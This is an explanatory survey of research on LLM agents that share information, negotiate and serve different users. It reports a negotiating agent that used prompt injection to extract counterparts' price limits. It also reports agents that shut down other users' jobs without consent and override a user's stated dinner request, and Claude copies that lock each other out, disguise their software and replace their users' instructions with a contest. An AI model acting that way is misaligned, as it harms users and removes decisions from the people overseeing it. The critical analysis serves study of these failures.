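A simple model shows why no single level of trust in other agents works in both of the following cases. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 1 to each point it knows itself and a weight of w to each point it hears from only one other agent, where 0 means ignoring the point and 1 means fully believing it. In the hidden profile at the start, the agent knows three points for A and one for B, and hears three more for B. It correctly chooses B only if 1 + 3w > 3, so w must be above 2/3. Now suppose another agent knows two true points for A, and a liar gives it three invented points for B. It correctly chooses A only if 3w < 2, so w must be below 2/3.

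No single value of w gives the right choice in both cases. An instruction to be more sceptical lowers w for honest and dishonest sources alike, so it protects the second agent but can make the first ignore the facts it needs. An instruction to be more trusting has the opposite effect.

Yan and colleagues observed something similar when they added three observers who had no evidence of their own and rarely endorsed either side's testimony. After reading the same discussions, the observers reached far fewer majorities for the liar's answer than the participants did (18 compared with 51), but almost the same number for the truth (32 compared with 31). When the observers joined the discussion, majorities for the liar's answer fell by 90%, but majorities for the truth also fell. The observers' caution mostly turned wrong answers into "unknown", which is useful if a mistake would be serious but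 doesn't recover the missing fact.

Encouraging disagreement also has mixed effects. When Li and colleagues instructed one agent in each group of four to dissent, accuracy on their three original tasks rose from 23% to 49% for GPT-4.1 groups but fell from 89% to 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash groups.

An agent can avoid both errors only if w depends on the source and the claim. It should be lower when other witnesses contradict the report, or when the source has been wrong before or would profit from being believed. It should be higher when the source was in a good position to know and nothing conflicts with its report. Anthropic notes that human institutions such as courts make these distinctions, discounting the testimony of interested parties but protecting a lone witness. Mythos 5 did well on both of Anthropic's tests, so a model can improve on one without getting worse on the other.

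In a hidden profile, no other member can confirm a private fact, so even an agent that judges sources well has nothing to check it against. Access to the original document would let agents accept a true report and reject a false one. Retrieval reduced failures in Pitre and colleagues' discussions, but they did not test it on groups with a liar. Forcing every agent to disclose its facts nearly solved Li and colleagues' hidden profiles, but their agents were all honest. Yan and colleagues also required every agent to testify, and a single liar misled or confused most of their groups.

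## How well do agents negotiate?

An agent in a negotiation has to reveal enough to reach a deal, but its counterpart can use that information to get better terms. Agents facing a hidden profile don't have this problem, because they all want the same answer and lose nothing by sharing what they know. Anthropic has seen agents negotiate unprompted, calling a truce when their instructions conflicted, but most of the evidence comes from planned sales between a buyer and a seller.

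### Dividing a surplus

Suppose one agent will sell a used bicycle for no less than $60 and another will pay no more than $100 for it. These limits are called their reservation prices. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the $40 gap is the surplus they can divide. At $70, for example, the buyer gains $30 and the seller gains $10.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing among such agreements. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which for a price p is

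(p − 60) × (100 − p).

The two gains add up to $40, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. So the price is $80 and each side gains $20. Nash proved that choosing the agreement with the largest product is the only rule that meets four conditions. No other agreement may be better for both sides, and sides in identical positions must gain equally. The result must also stay the same if one side measures its gains in different units, or if an agreement that the rule did not choose becomes unavailable.

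An outside option is what a party can get if the talks fail. If the buyer finds an equally good bicycle elsewhere for $90, it has no reason to pay more than $90 for this one. The surplus shrinks to $30 and the equal-split price falls to $75, so the buyer saves $5 without using the other offer. This assumes the seller takes the threat to leave seriously. In some models where the parties take turns making offers, the seller can ignore it, because a buyer who expects to pay $80 wouldn't leave to pay $90.

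When price is the only issue, whatever one side gains the other loses. With more issues, both can gain by trading concessions. Suppose a landlord and a tenant have agreed on the rent but not on the move-in date or the length of the lease. An early date is worth $300 to the tenant and costs the landlord $100. A long lease is worth $300 to the landlord and costs the tenant $100. If they meet halfway on both, each gains 150 − 50 = $100. If the landlord gives way completely on the date and the tenant on the lease, each gains 300 − 100 = $200. To find this trade, each has to learn which issue matters more to the other.

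### How a test negotiation works

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early test platform called NegotiationArena. In its selling game, only the seller is told that an object cost 40 units of play money to make, and only the buyer is told that the object is worth 60 to the buyer. The seller opens, and the agents take turns writing their reasoning, a message and a formal offer in separate fields. The software passes on everything except the reasoning. The game ends when one agent accepts the other's offer, or without a deal after ten turns.

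Putting offers in a separate field lets software work out the result without interpreting the conversation. However, Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found four contracts in which an agent had entered the unit price as the total payment. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports better outcomes from structured protocols than from unstructured chat.

Researchers measure whether the agents reach a deal, how much joint value it creates, and who gets that value. In the selling game, every deal creates the same joint value of 20, and the price only divides it. In the lease example, the joint value is $200 or $400 depending on the terms. A high deal rate isn't always good, because some pairs have no price that suits both and shouldn't make a deal. Joint value also leaves out people outside the negotiation, such as customers when sellers collude.

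Bianchi and colleagues ran 60 price negotiations for each ordered pair of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1. The seller's production cost was 40 and a price of 50 would have split the gains equally, but most pairings averaged less than 50. GPT-4 was the best buyer and paid about 41 on average, which left the seller almost no profit. Some of the low prices came from confusion, as when GPT-3.5 mistook its production cost for its target price in a fifth of its games as seller.

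### Deals are easy, good terms are harder

Current models nearly always reach a deal when one is possible. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as buyers and sellers against a simulated counterpart with a hidden reservation price, urgency and attitude. Ordinary software made the counterpart's decisions, and a language model only put them into words. Every model therefore faced the same opponents, which isn't possible when two language models negotiate with each other. Each model played 1,800 negotiations, a third of which had no price that suited both sides.

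The last column of this table converts each agent's average share of the surplus into the price it would pay for the bicycle.

| Agent | Deals, when possible | Share of surplus per deal | Equivalent price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 95% | 72% | $71 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 70% | $72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 61% | $76 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% | $79 |
| Simple rule | 99.9% | 39% | $85 |
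| GPT-4o-mini | 52% | 36% | $85 |

The simple rule concedes 30% of the remaining distance to its reservation price with each offer. It did better than GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model, but worse than all the others. Doubao had the highest deal rate of any model and one of the lowest shares of the surplus, so a ranking by deal rate would have been misleading. The models were also good at walking away. The 13 models agreed to a deal only once in 7,800 negotiations where no deal made sense.

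The models' main weakness was handling uncertainty about the other side. Over ten rounds of talks, the strong models' estimates of the counterpart's hidden traits did not improve. All 13 models got slightly worse terms when the counterpart's messages contained real clues to its attitude, apparently because friendly messages led them to concede too much. Zhang and colleagues also gave agents the correct probabilities for the hidden traits. For Claude Opus 4.7, this closed only 1% of the gap to the best possible strategy, while revealing the traits themselves, such as the counterpart's reservation price, closed all of it.

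Liang and Xu studied joint value in a harder negotiation. A shop and its supplier had to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment, and only the shop knew whether demand was high or low. The wrong quantity reduced the profit available to both. They ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The table covers the 2,160 in which a model negotiated with a copy of itself under the standard rules.

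| Models | Deals | Joint profit, as share of maximum | Rounds | Deals that lost money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship (such as GPT-5.2) | 100% | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Middle (such as GPT-5-mini) | 99.9% | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Older (such as GPT-4o-mini) | 96.8% | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |

The older models' results varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 98.7% of the maximum joint profit, about as much as the flagships, while GPT-4o-mini reached 84.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the only one of the three older models that can reason before answering, which may matter more than their age.

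Perfectly rational parties would have needed 1.25 rounds on average, and the agents took almost three. If each round of delay reduces a deal's value at the rates given in the prompts, the agents lost about a third of the possible joint profit. But a round between language models takes seconds, and Liang and Xu present this figure as a stress test, not an estimate of actual losses from delay.

### Does the stronger model get more?

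Within one family of models, the stronger ones usually negotiate better. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents haggle over real electronics, vehicles and houses. When six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 negotiated with one another, the larger versions got bigger discounts as buyers and gave smaller discounts as sellers.

Zhu and colleagues also paired weaker models with DeepSeek-R1, one of the best negotiators of the nine they tested. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed on prices 6% below retail on average. The discount fell to 3% when GPT-3.5 was the buyer and rose to 17% when it was the seller, so using a weak agent cost sellers more than it cost buyers. The comparison covers only 39 negotiations, because the researchers used just the cases that every pairing had completed.

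A model's general strength predicts its negotiating results less well across model families than within them. When Liang and Xu had each model negotiate with a copy of itself, the buyer got 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Copies are equally strong, so these differences must come from how the models play each role. Qwen's tendency to favour the buyer hurt Qwen3-Max when it sold to flagship models from OpenAI and Google, and it kept only 27% of the surplus. Against other companies' models, Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer. A firm that chose its agent from a general ranking of models could therefore end up with one that buys or sells badly.

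The prompt had an even larger effect on the split, through the figures it gave for each side's patience. In a model of bargaining that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, each round of delay multiplies the buyer's gain by δ_B and the seller's by δ_S. If both sides know everything and the buyer makes the first offer, the buyer's share of the surplus is

(1 − δ_S) / (1 − δ_B × δ_S).

With both patience factors at 0.9, the buyer gets 0.1 / 0.19 = 53%. If the buyer's factor falls to 0.4, it gets 0.1 / 0.64 = 16%, because it loses more by waiting than the seller does. Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the variation in the split that their design produced to these patience factors. They suggest that a firm could gain by instructing its agent to be more patient than the firm is. However, they told each agent the other's factor. In a real negotiation, an agent would have no particular reason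 to believe the factor its counterpart claimed.

### Warm and dominant agents

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, tested prompts on a much larger scale, with a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent negotiated with every other in three scenarios: the sale of a chair, a lease and a job offer. There were about 120,000 negotiations in total, though Liang and Xu cite a later count of 182,812. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so any differences between them came from the prompts.

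GPT-4.5 scored each prompt for warmth (being friendly and sympathetic) and dominance (being assertive and focused on winning). Warm agents reached more deals. In the lease and job scenarios, where agents could trade concessions, they also created more joint value and earned more points. In completed deals, however, warm agents earned less than others, while dominant agents earned more but created less joint value.

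These results fit together if warm agents complete difficult negotiations that others abandon. In an invented example, a warm agent gets $16 of the $40 surplus on the bicycle and makes a deal 90% of the time, while a dominant one gets $20 but makes a deal only 65% of the time. The warm agent earns less per deal but more overall, averaging $14.40 per negotiation compared with $13 for the dominant one. Vaccaro and colleagues did not assign warmth at random, so the warm prompts may also have been better in other ways.

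The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, which means sending text that another agent mistakes for an instruction. It tricked its counterparts into revealing what they would accept, then pressed them whenever they offered less. Its counterparts' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4% of the competition. The agent with the best combined results was prompted to prepare first by working out its priorities, its price limits and what the other side might want. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations. It ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value and the 93rd for the value it claimed, and its counterparts rated it highly.

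Rudeness had a similar trade-off in NegotiationArena. In a game about dividing $100, Bianchi and colleagues told one GPT-4 agent to be cunning and insult its opponent. The rude agent got the larger share in 82% of the games that had a winner, but its average payoff hardly changed because more games ended with nothing for either side. Telling agents to fake desperation worked better, improving their results by about 20%.

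All of these results come from models that are weak negotiators by current standards. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested newer models and found no detectable benefit from aggressive instructions. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mainly because their owners had asked for higher prices from the start. Aggressive buyers paid no less than others. The study was much smaller than the competition, so it could have missed a modest effect.

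### First offers and first proposals

An opening offer can act as an anchor that pulls the final price towards it. In 100 games between GPT-4 agents, Bianchi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the seller's first price and the final one. The agents tended to split the difference between the last two offers, which would produce this correlation because a higher opening price raises every later midpoint. But the seller's production cost also varied between games. A seller with higher costs would ask for more and settle for more even without anchoring, so the correlation probably overstates the effect.

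Splitting the difference also led to plain mistakes. When the buyer valued the object at about ten times its production cost, it answered the seller's first price with a higher offer 41% of the time. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) describes another kind of anchor. In negotiations over a house, GPT-4o-mini consistently settled on about $225,000, regardless of which side had the stronger position.

A buyer's own budget can have the same effect. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, some agents revealed their budget when the seller asked, despite instructions not to unless necessary. The seller then aimed for that figure even when it was above the retail price, and the buyer accepted. Average discounts were almost nine percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because an agent with a small budget can only buy at a low price. But some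 agents with budgets above the retail price accepted the first affordable offer without trying for a better one.

In a market with many sellers, an agent also has to decide how long to keep looking. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which agents for 100 customers could search among 300 businesses, ask questions, receive proposals and pay. A customer benefited only if the order included everything requested. When the software gave agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers.

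When agents had to search for businesses themselves, increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Even with more results, most models contacted only a few businesses.

The models also favoured whichever business replied first. They chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third, which gave fast businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Customers didn't necessarily lose money, since the first proposal may have been as good as the others. But this habit hurts customers when a later proposal is better, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that it contributed to the worse results with more options. If real shopping agents behaved this way, businesses would have more reason to reply quickly than to lower their prices.

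Newer models negotiate better terms than the first offer, at least with a single supplier. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) has agents run a simulated online business for a year. The 18 models tested kept between 60% and 81% of the bargaining range, with Claude Opus 4.7 the highest, whereas accepting each supplier's opening quote would have left them with 50%.

### Breaking the principal's limits

A price outside the range causes the principal a loss, while even a poor price within it is better than no deal. Zhu and colleagues told buyers never to exceed their budget and sellers never to go below the wholesale cost. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the budget in 12% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6%, mostly when the budget was low. Although OpenAI's o3 was the best negotiator overall, it overspent in 2.7% of cases, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini.

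How often agents accept a loss also depends heavily on the situation. Flagship models never did so in Liang and Xu's two-party tests. But *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), in which one seller deals with several possible buyers, reports that some leading models sold below cost in as many as 38% of negotiations. Training on the task reduced below-cost sales by a small open model, Qwen3-30B, from 7.5% of negotiations to none of 256, while its share of the surplus rose from 19% to 77%.

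Liang and Xu recommend that software check the profit of every contract before a weaker model can accept it. The check is easy when the limit is a number, and it works even if the model ignores its instructions. But it wouldn't help a buyer whose agent agrees to pay $99 for the bicycle, because that price is within the buyer's limit.

### Do people notice that their agent is weaker?

In December 2025, Anthropic tested how well agents negotiate over real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each person then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted items, made offers and closed deals in a chat channel, without consulting their owners. In the market whose deals were honoured, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

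Anthropic ran four versions of this market at once. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead of Opus. The same people offered the same items in every version, so Anthropic could compare the two models' results.

People with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These are large differences for items with a median price of $12. One broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

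The participants rated the deals as equally fair. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Anthropic also asked them to rank their results from the four markets without telling them which model they had in each. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher.

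Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this, but the rankings are inconclusive. With only 28 people, a 17 to 11 split is compatible with either no preference or a strong preference for Opus in a larger group. People also ranked the markets based on everything they had bought and sold, so someone could reasonably prefer the one where they got a snowboard they liked, even at a worse price.

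Outside an experiment, a loss like this would be even harder to notice, because an ordinary user sees only one set of results, while Anthropic's participants could compare four. If an agent pays $90 for the bicycle and its user was willing to pay $100, the user sees a $10 saving and can't know that another agent would have paid $75. A company making thousands of purchases could measure the difference by trying several models.

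*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies. One is to give everyone an agent of some basic quality. The other is to certify agents' abilities, so that people can have their own agents deal only with agents of similar strength. Certification would have to account for roles as well as general ability, since Qwen3-Max did badly as a seller despite being among the strongest models Liang and Xu tested.

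## What happens when agents serve different people or receive conflicting orders?

Most of the teams described so far had one goal, so researchers could check whether the program ran or the answer was right. When agents serve different people, there may be no agreed measure of success. For example, four scientists might share a computing budget that covers only a third of the jobs they want to run. If nobody has decided whose work matters most, there is no correct plan to compare the agents' plan with. Bargaining theory has rules for dividing gains, but they require knowing what each outcome is worth to each party.

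Each agent also knows mainly its own user's wishes, and may not know even those well. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees' agents traded books after a five-minute chat about what their owners liked to read. An agent's ranking of the books matched its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. According to *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, developers have implicitly optimised most existing systems for a single principal.

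### One agent for everyone, or one each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, measured what a group loses when a separate agent acts for each person. Each of its 77 scenarios, set in four environments, has too little of some shared resource to satisfy everyone.

In the first environment, 4 to 16 researchers have jobs running overnight on a shared token budget. In the second, a merge queue, four programmers each want a fix added to a program before a release deadline, but the test machines can't check them all in time. In the third, a clinic with a full calendar, an agent can fit in an urgent patient only by moving a routine appointment. In the fourth, assistants for 4 to 16 people share a food order or a booking, and one person's request affects what the others can have.

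The users are scripts and language models, not people. The researchers compared a coordinator, a single agent that receives every user's request, with a team in which each user has an agent and the agents can message each other. They tested up to five models in each environment. This table gives results for the two Claude models.

| Environment and measure | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, one each | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, one each |
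|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget: value of finished jobs, as share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue: value of merged fixes, as share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, all facts in one call: urgent patient seen in time, moved patient rebooked | 83% | 71% | 89% | 85% |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls: same measure | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |
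| Group orders and bookings: special request honoured | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

The other models had similar problems. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped the most in the clinic, from 93% to 57%, when the facts came in several calls. Teams without a message channel did far worse on the token budget, reaching 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

The researchers gave each job a value based on what its user had written about deadlines and consequences, and the agents had to infer these priorities without seeing the values. The percentages for the first two environments therefore depend partly on the researchers' judgement of whose work mattered most. The researchers also kept only clinic scenarios that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle well, which favours the coordinator. The Claude models ran without reasoning, but the GPT models used reasoning and their results still dropped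 in teams.

Paliskara and colleagues released 74 of the scenarios, all but the three about the merge queue, as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

### A budget that nobody cuts

In one of the budget scenarios, four users have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, and the budget is 100 million. Nadia's 40 jobs provide evidence for an executive review on Monday. Viktor wants ten runs for a paper, though the later ones add less than the first few. Omar's 40 jobs are routine checks, and he says to drop as many as necessary. Rosa's job is the largest, at 90 million tokens, but she can wait until Friday.

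All the jobs start automatically and together use 320,000 tokens a minute. If no agent intervenes, they exhaust the budget in a little over five hours, but most need 15 hours to finish. Nearly all of them would then be about a third done and worth nothing. An agent that had read all four requests could postpone Rosa's and Omar's jobs, run all of Nadia's and have enough tokens left for five of Viktor's. In the team, each agent starts with only its own user's request. It can see the others' jobs on a dashboard and ask about them, but one of the agents has to ask first.

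In larger teams, a smaller share of agents ever tried to change a job. With Sonnet 5, the share fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16, or from about 2.6 active agents to 1.6. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%, but the number of active agents rose from about three to four. The team sizes used different scenarios, so the tasks may explain some of this. Teams with fewer active agents also tended to score lower, but low scores were most strongly linked to tokens spent on jobs that never finished.

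GPT and Qwen agents shut down other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with these shutdowns usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, presumably because the shutdowns freed part of the budget. Whether this is good behaviour depends on how success is measured, which remains undefined. The total value went up, but users could lose work that their agents had not agreed to give up. Opus 5 also spread results more evenly among users than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models did.

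### Darius's dinner

Four colleagues order dinner together with a $92 limit. One of them, Darius, has coeliac disease, and the restaurants' certified gluten-free meals are expensive. His notes tell his assistant not to spend the team's money on one, because he is happy with two gluten-free side dishes and wants the others fed properly first. With his sides, the order comes to $91.90. If another agent adds a certified meal for him, it may seem considerate, but it overrides his request.

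Such overrides occurred in 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model. In more than 90% of cases where an agent edited another person's items against that person's request, it had not yet heard from that person's agent. Agents also made claims about people's preferences, health and other matters that nothing they had read supported. Opus 5, acting as judge, found at least one such claim in 58% of runs with Opus 5 agents and 53% of runs with Sonnet 5 agents. A second check looked for support the judge had missed, but the researchers didn't compare its verdicts with human judgments. They also didn't establish that overrides or unsupported claims caused the failed orders.

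Unread messages are a more likely cause. In 94% to 99% of completed orders, the agent that placed the order had been sent the special request, but it had the request in context when ordering only 47% to 67% of the time. Messages reached an agent only between its turns, so an agent in the middle of a long turn could pay without seeing a request that had already been sent. Teams honoured 56% to 68% of requests that were in context and 19% to 36% of those that weren't. Part of the loss therefore comes from how this test delivers messages. But even with the request in context, teams did worse than the coordinators (88% and 75%), so the agents must have ignored or undone some requests they had read.

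Agents at the clinic also failed some patients despite having the necessary information. Dennis Ashfold, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, calls to postpone next week's blood test. An hour later his daughter calls about her inhaler, reaches a different agent and mentions that he has just started an antibiotic. Neither call sounds urgent, but together they mean that he needs a test today. In 80% of the cases like this that Opus 5 teams missed, at least one agent had all the facts by the end of the morning. The agents usually booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Opus 5 teams did better when they could share information only through patients' records and the calendar than when they could also message each other directly (81% compared with 70%).

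### Which fixes helped where

For the token budget, the researchers added a leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Teams with a leader did better at every size, whether the leader alone could change jobs or could only advise. When told to rank jobs strictly by value, leaders of four- and eight-user teams beat the coordinator. But that comparison is uneven, because the leader was told to put the budget where it did the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone.

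The merge queue helps separate the effect of a leader from the effect of stated priorities. In the hardest scenario, adding a leader with no guidance cut the result from 65% to 38% with Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% with Sonnet 5. Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's order of priority reached 97% without a leader. Sonnet 5 agents also needed a rule that the lowest-ranked fix drops out at once, and with it they reached 95%. The researchers ran these last two versions only five times each, but the differences are large. A leader seems to help mainly by supplying priorities, and someone with authority still has to set them.

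For group orders, Paliskara and colleagues reran team attempts that had failed. The table shows how many of the reruns honoured the special request.

| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 30% |
| Only a leader can place the order | 47% | 29% |
| No ordering with unread messages | 73% | 62% |
| Same, plus notes on each person's items and a sign-off from each agent | 79% | 72% |

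Nearly half of the failed Opus 5 orders succeeded when retried unchanged, so the second row shows no benefit from a leader. Making the agent read its messages did help. Written house rules, such as not changing other people's items without asking, helped less. In fresh runs, the rules raised success from 44% to 58% with Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% with Sonnet 5, but Opus 5 agents overrode requests about as often as before.

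In the clinic, by contrast, it was enough to instruct agents in writing not to send an urgent patient away without a same-day visit, to act on what relatives mention, and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 71% to 95% with Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% with Sonnet 5. Both rates are higher than the coordinators', but the coordinators didn't get the new instructions.

A single agent often can't serve everyone. The coordinator in the dinner scenario could read all four colleagues' health notes, but strangers or rival companies would be unlikely to allow one agent to read their private information.

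### Three agents, three languages, one program

In these scenarios, a sensible compromise was nearly always available. In an experiment reported in August 2026, Anthropic tested what agents do when there is none. Three copies of the same Claude model had to rewrite the same program, which ran on a shared machine, each in a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 such groups per model and watched each for four hours.

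With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of the machine and disguised their own software so that the others wouldn't remove it. Nobody had told them to attack anyone, but each was removing what looked like an obstacle to its task.

Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes. A run ended by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all three agreed on a resolution, which could mean that they all stood down. The rest never settled. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models, most runs ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

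The 98% figure describes only how the conflicts ended. Anthropic counts as truces some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, in which one agent first won by locking the others out, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. It notes that Mythos-class models often shut out their rivals before resolving the conflict productively, and that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. A reversed lockout does less harm than a permanent one, but even a short one could do significant damage on a machine serving real customers.

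*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, points out that Anthropic deliberately gave the agents contradictory tasks and full control of the machine. These two conditions seldom occur together in normal use. Anthropic based the experiment on something it had seen in a real deployment, but the results can't show how often such conflicts happen. They also come only from groups of identical Claude models.

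### A contest that two users lost

In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their hostile software, explained the conflict in writing and asked for a person to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, they settled the conflict themselves by agreeing to test the program's performance in each language and keep the best performer. The Rust agent had reasoned beforehand that Rust would probably win, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents handed over the program and gave up the rewrites their users had ordered.

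The contest had some merit. It stopped the sabotage, used a test that anyone could repeat and left a working program. The program could be in only one language, so two users were going to be disappointed whatever happened. Many human teams settle technical disputes the same way.

But no user had said that speed should decide. The one who asked for Go might have had a team that knows only Go, in which case a faster Rust program would be useless to them. The contest also wasn't neutral, because its proposer expected to win, whereas a random draw would have given each language a one in three chance. The commentary concludes that although the truce succeeded, the delegation failed because the agents replaced their users' instructions with their own agreement.

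That criticism seems right. An agent may have to settle small conflicts by itself, and the users in the dinner scenarios told their assistants to do so without waiting for them. Choosing the language for a whole program is a much larger decision and is hard to reverse. The agents had also discovered that their instructions were contradictory, a mistake that only the people who gave the instructions could correct. The agents could have stopped, kept all three versions and reported the conflict. If the losing agents had waited for an answer before conceding, the contest would even have given the users useful evidence.

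The commentary recommends limiting agents' permissions, letting the system halt them when instructions conflict, and having someone outside the group give the work final approval. It also argues that a leader is effective only with real powers. The token-budget results are evidence against this claim, because leaders that could only advise also helped. However, the users in that case had told their agents to follow the leader's decisions. Tighter permissions would have prevented the lockouts, but the three agents would still have needed a person to choose the language.

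## What did the Smallville simulation build, and what did it show?

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) simulated a town called Smallville, whose 25 residents were designed to live through ordinary days and seem lifelike, rather than to complete a task such as writing a program. The simulation covered two days in the town and ran on GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The paper introduced the term "generative agent" for an agent that uses memory, reflection and planning to imitate a person's everyday behaviour.

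Park and colleagues judged the agents by believability, meaning how lifelike their behaviour seemed to observers. Game designers had pursued this goal for four decades, mostly by writing rules for each character. To hold a party in such a game, a designer would have to script dozens of characters. Park and colleagues wanted to know whether telling one agent that she wanted to give a party would be enough. They compare the agents to animated Disney characters and note that describing the agents as doing things is only shorthand.

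### A town made of sentences

Each resident started with a one-paragraph biography. John Lin's biography describes him as a pharmacist who loves to help people, lives with his wife Mei and their son Eddy, and thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is kind. The software split each biography into phrases and stored each one as a memory.

The town had houses, shops, a college, a park, a bar and a café. The software stored these places as a tree, in which the town contained a house, the house contained a kitchen, and the kitchen contained a stove. Each agent had its own copy of the parts it had seen, and this copy could go out of date. To carry out an action, the language model chose a building, then a room, then an object, and ordinary game software moved the character there. The model also updated the state of objects, so when the café's owner, Isabella Rodriguez, made an espresso, the coffee machine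 changed from "off" to "brewing coffee".

### Which memories an agent retrieves

An agent's experiences soon filled more text than GPT-3.5's context could hold. Summarising them all produced bland answers. Asked what she was passionate about, Isabella talked about collaboration and a clean café. Park and colleagues instead kept a complete list of each agent's experiences, called the memory stream, and selected a few memories for each decision. The software gives every memory a score,

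score = recency + importance + relevance,

and puts the highest-scoring ones into the context until it is full.

Recency starts at 1 and falls by 0.5% for each simulated hour since the agent last retrieved the memory. After a day it is 0.995²⁴, or about 0.89. Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the agent forms the memory. The model gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking one's crush out on a date. Relevance is how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation, which the software calculates by comparing lists of numbers that represent the two texts. The software then rescales all three scores so that the lowest value among the agent's memories becomes 0 and the highest 1.

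Suppose another resident, Maria Lopez, asked her crush out a day ago and cleaned her room an hour ago, and has retrieved neither memory since. Her oldest memory is 48 hours old and has a raw recency of 0.786, while her newest was formed just now and has a raw recency of 1. The memory of asking her crush out has a raw recency of 0.887, which rescales to (0.887 − 0.786) / (1 − 0.786) = 0.47. If her memories range in importance from 1 to 10, asking her crush out, rated 8, rescales to 7/9 = 0.78, and cleaning her room, rated 2, rescales to 1/9 = 0.11. Suppose also that both memories have a relevance of 0.50.

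| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked her crush out, a day ago | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Cleaned her room, an hour ago | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 1.59 |

The older memory ranks higher because it is more important. With the same range of memories, it would rank below the cleaning once it was about 32 hours old. Rescaling makes age matter much more than the slow decay suggests, because a two-day-old memory loses only a fifth of its raw recency but scores 0 after rescaling. Retrieving a memory resets its recency, so memories an agent uses often stay near the top.

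The importance scores may not match human judgement. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (Gao, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) used the same architecture with GPT-4o and had eight software engineers choose among three suggested outputs at each step. For importance scores, the engineers' choice matched the model's top choice only 29.3% of the time, slightly less than the 33% expected from choosing at random. But only one engineer judged each case, so it isn't clear how often two would have agreed. Replacing the importance scores with better ones had only small and inconsistent effects on the agents' behaviour.

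### Reflection

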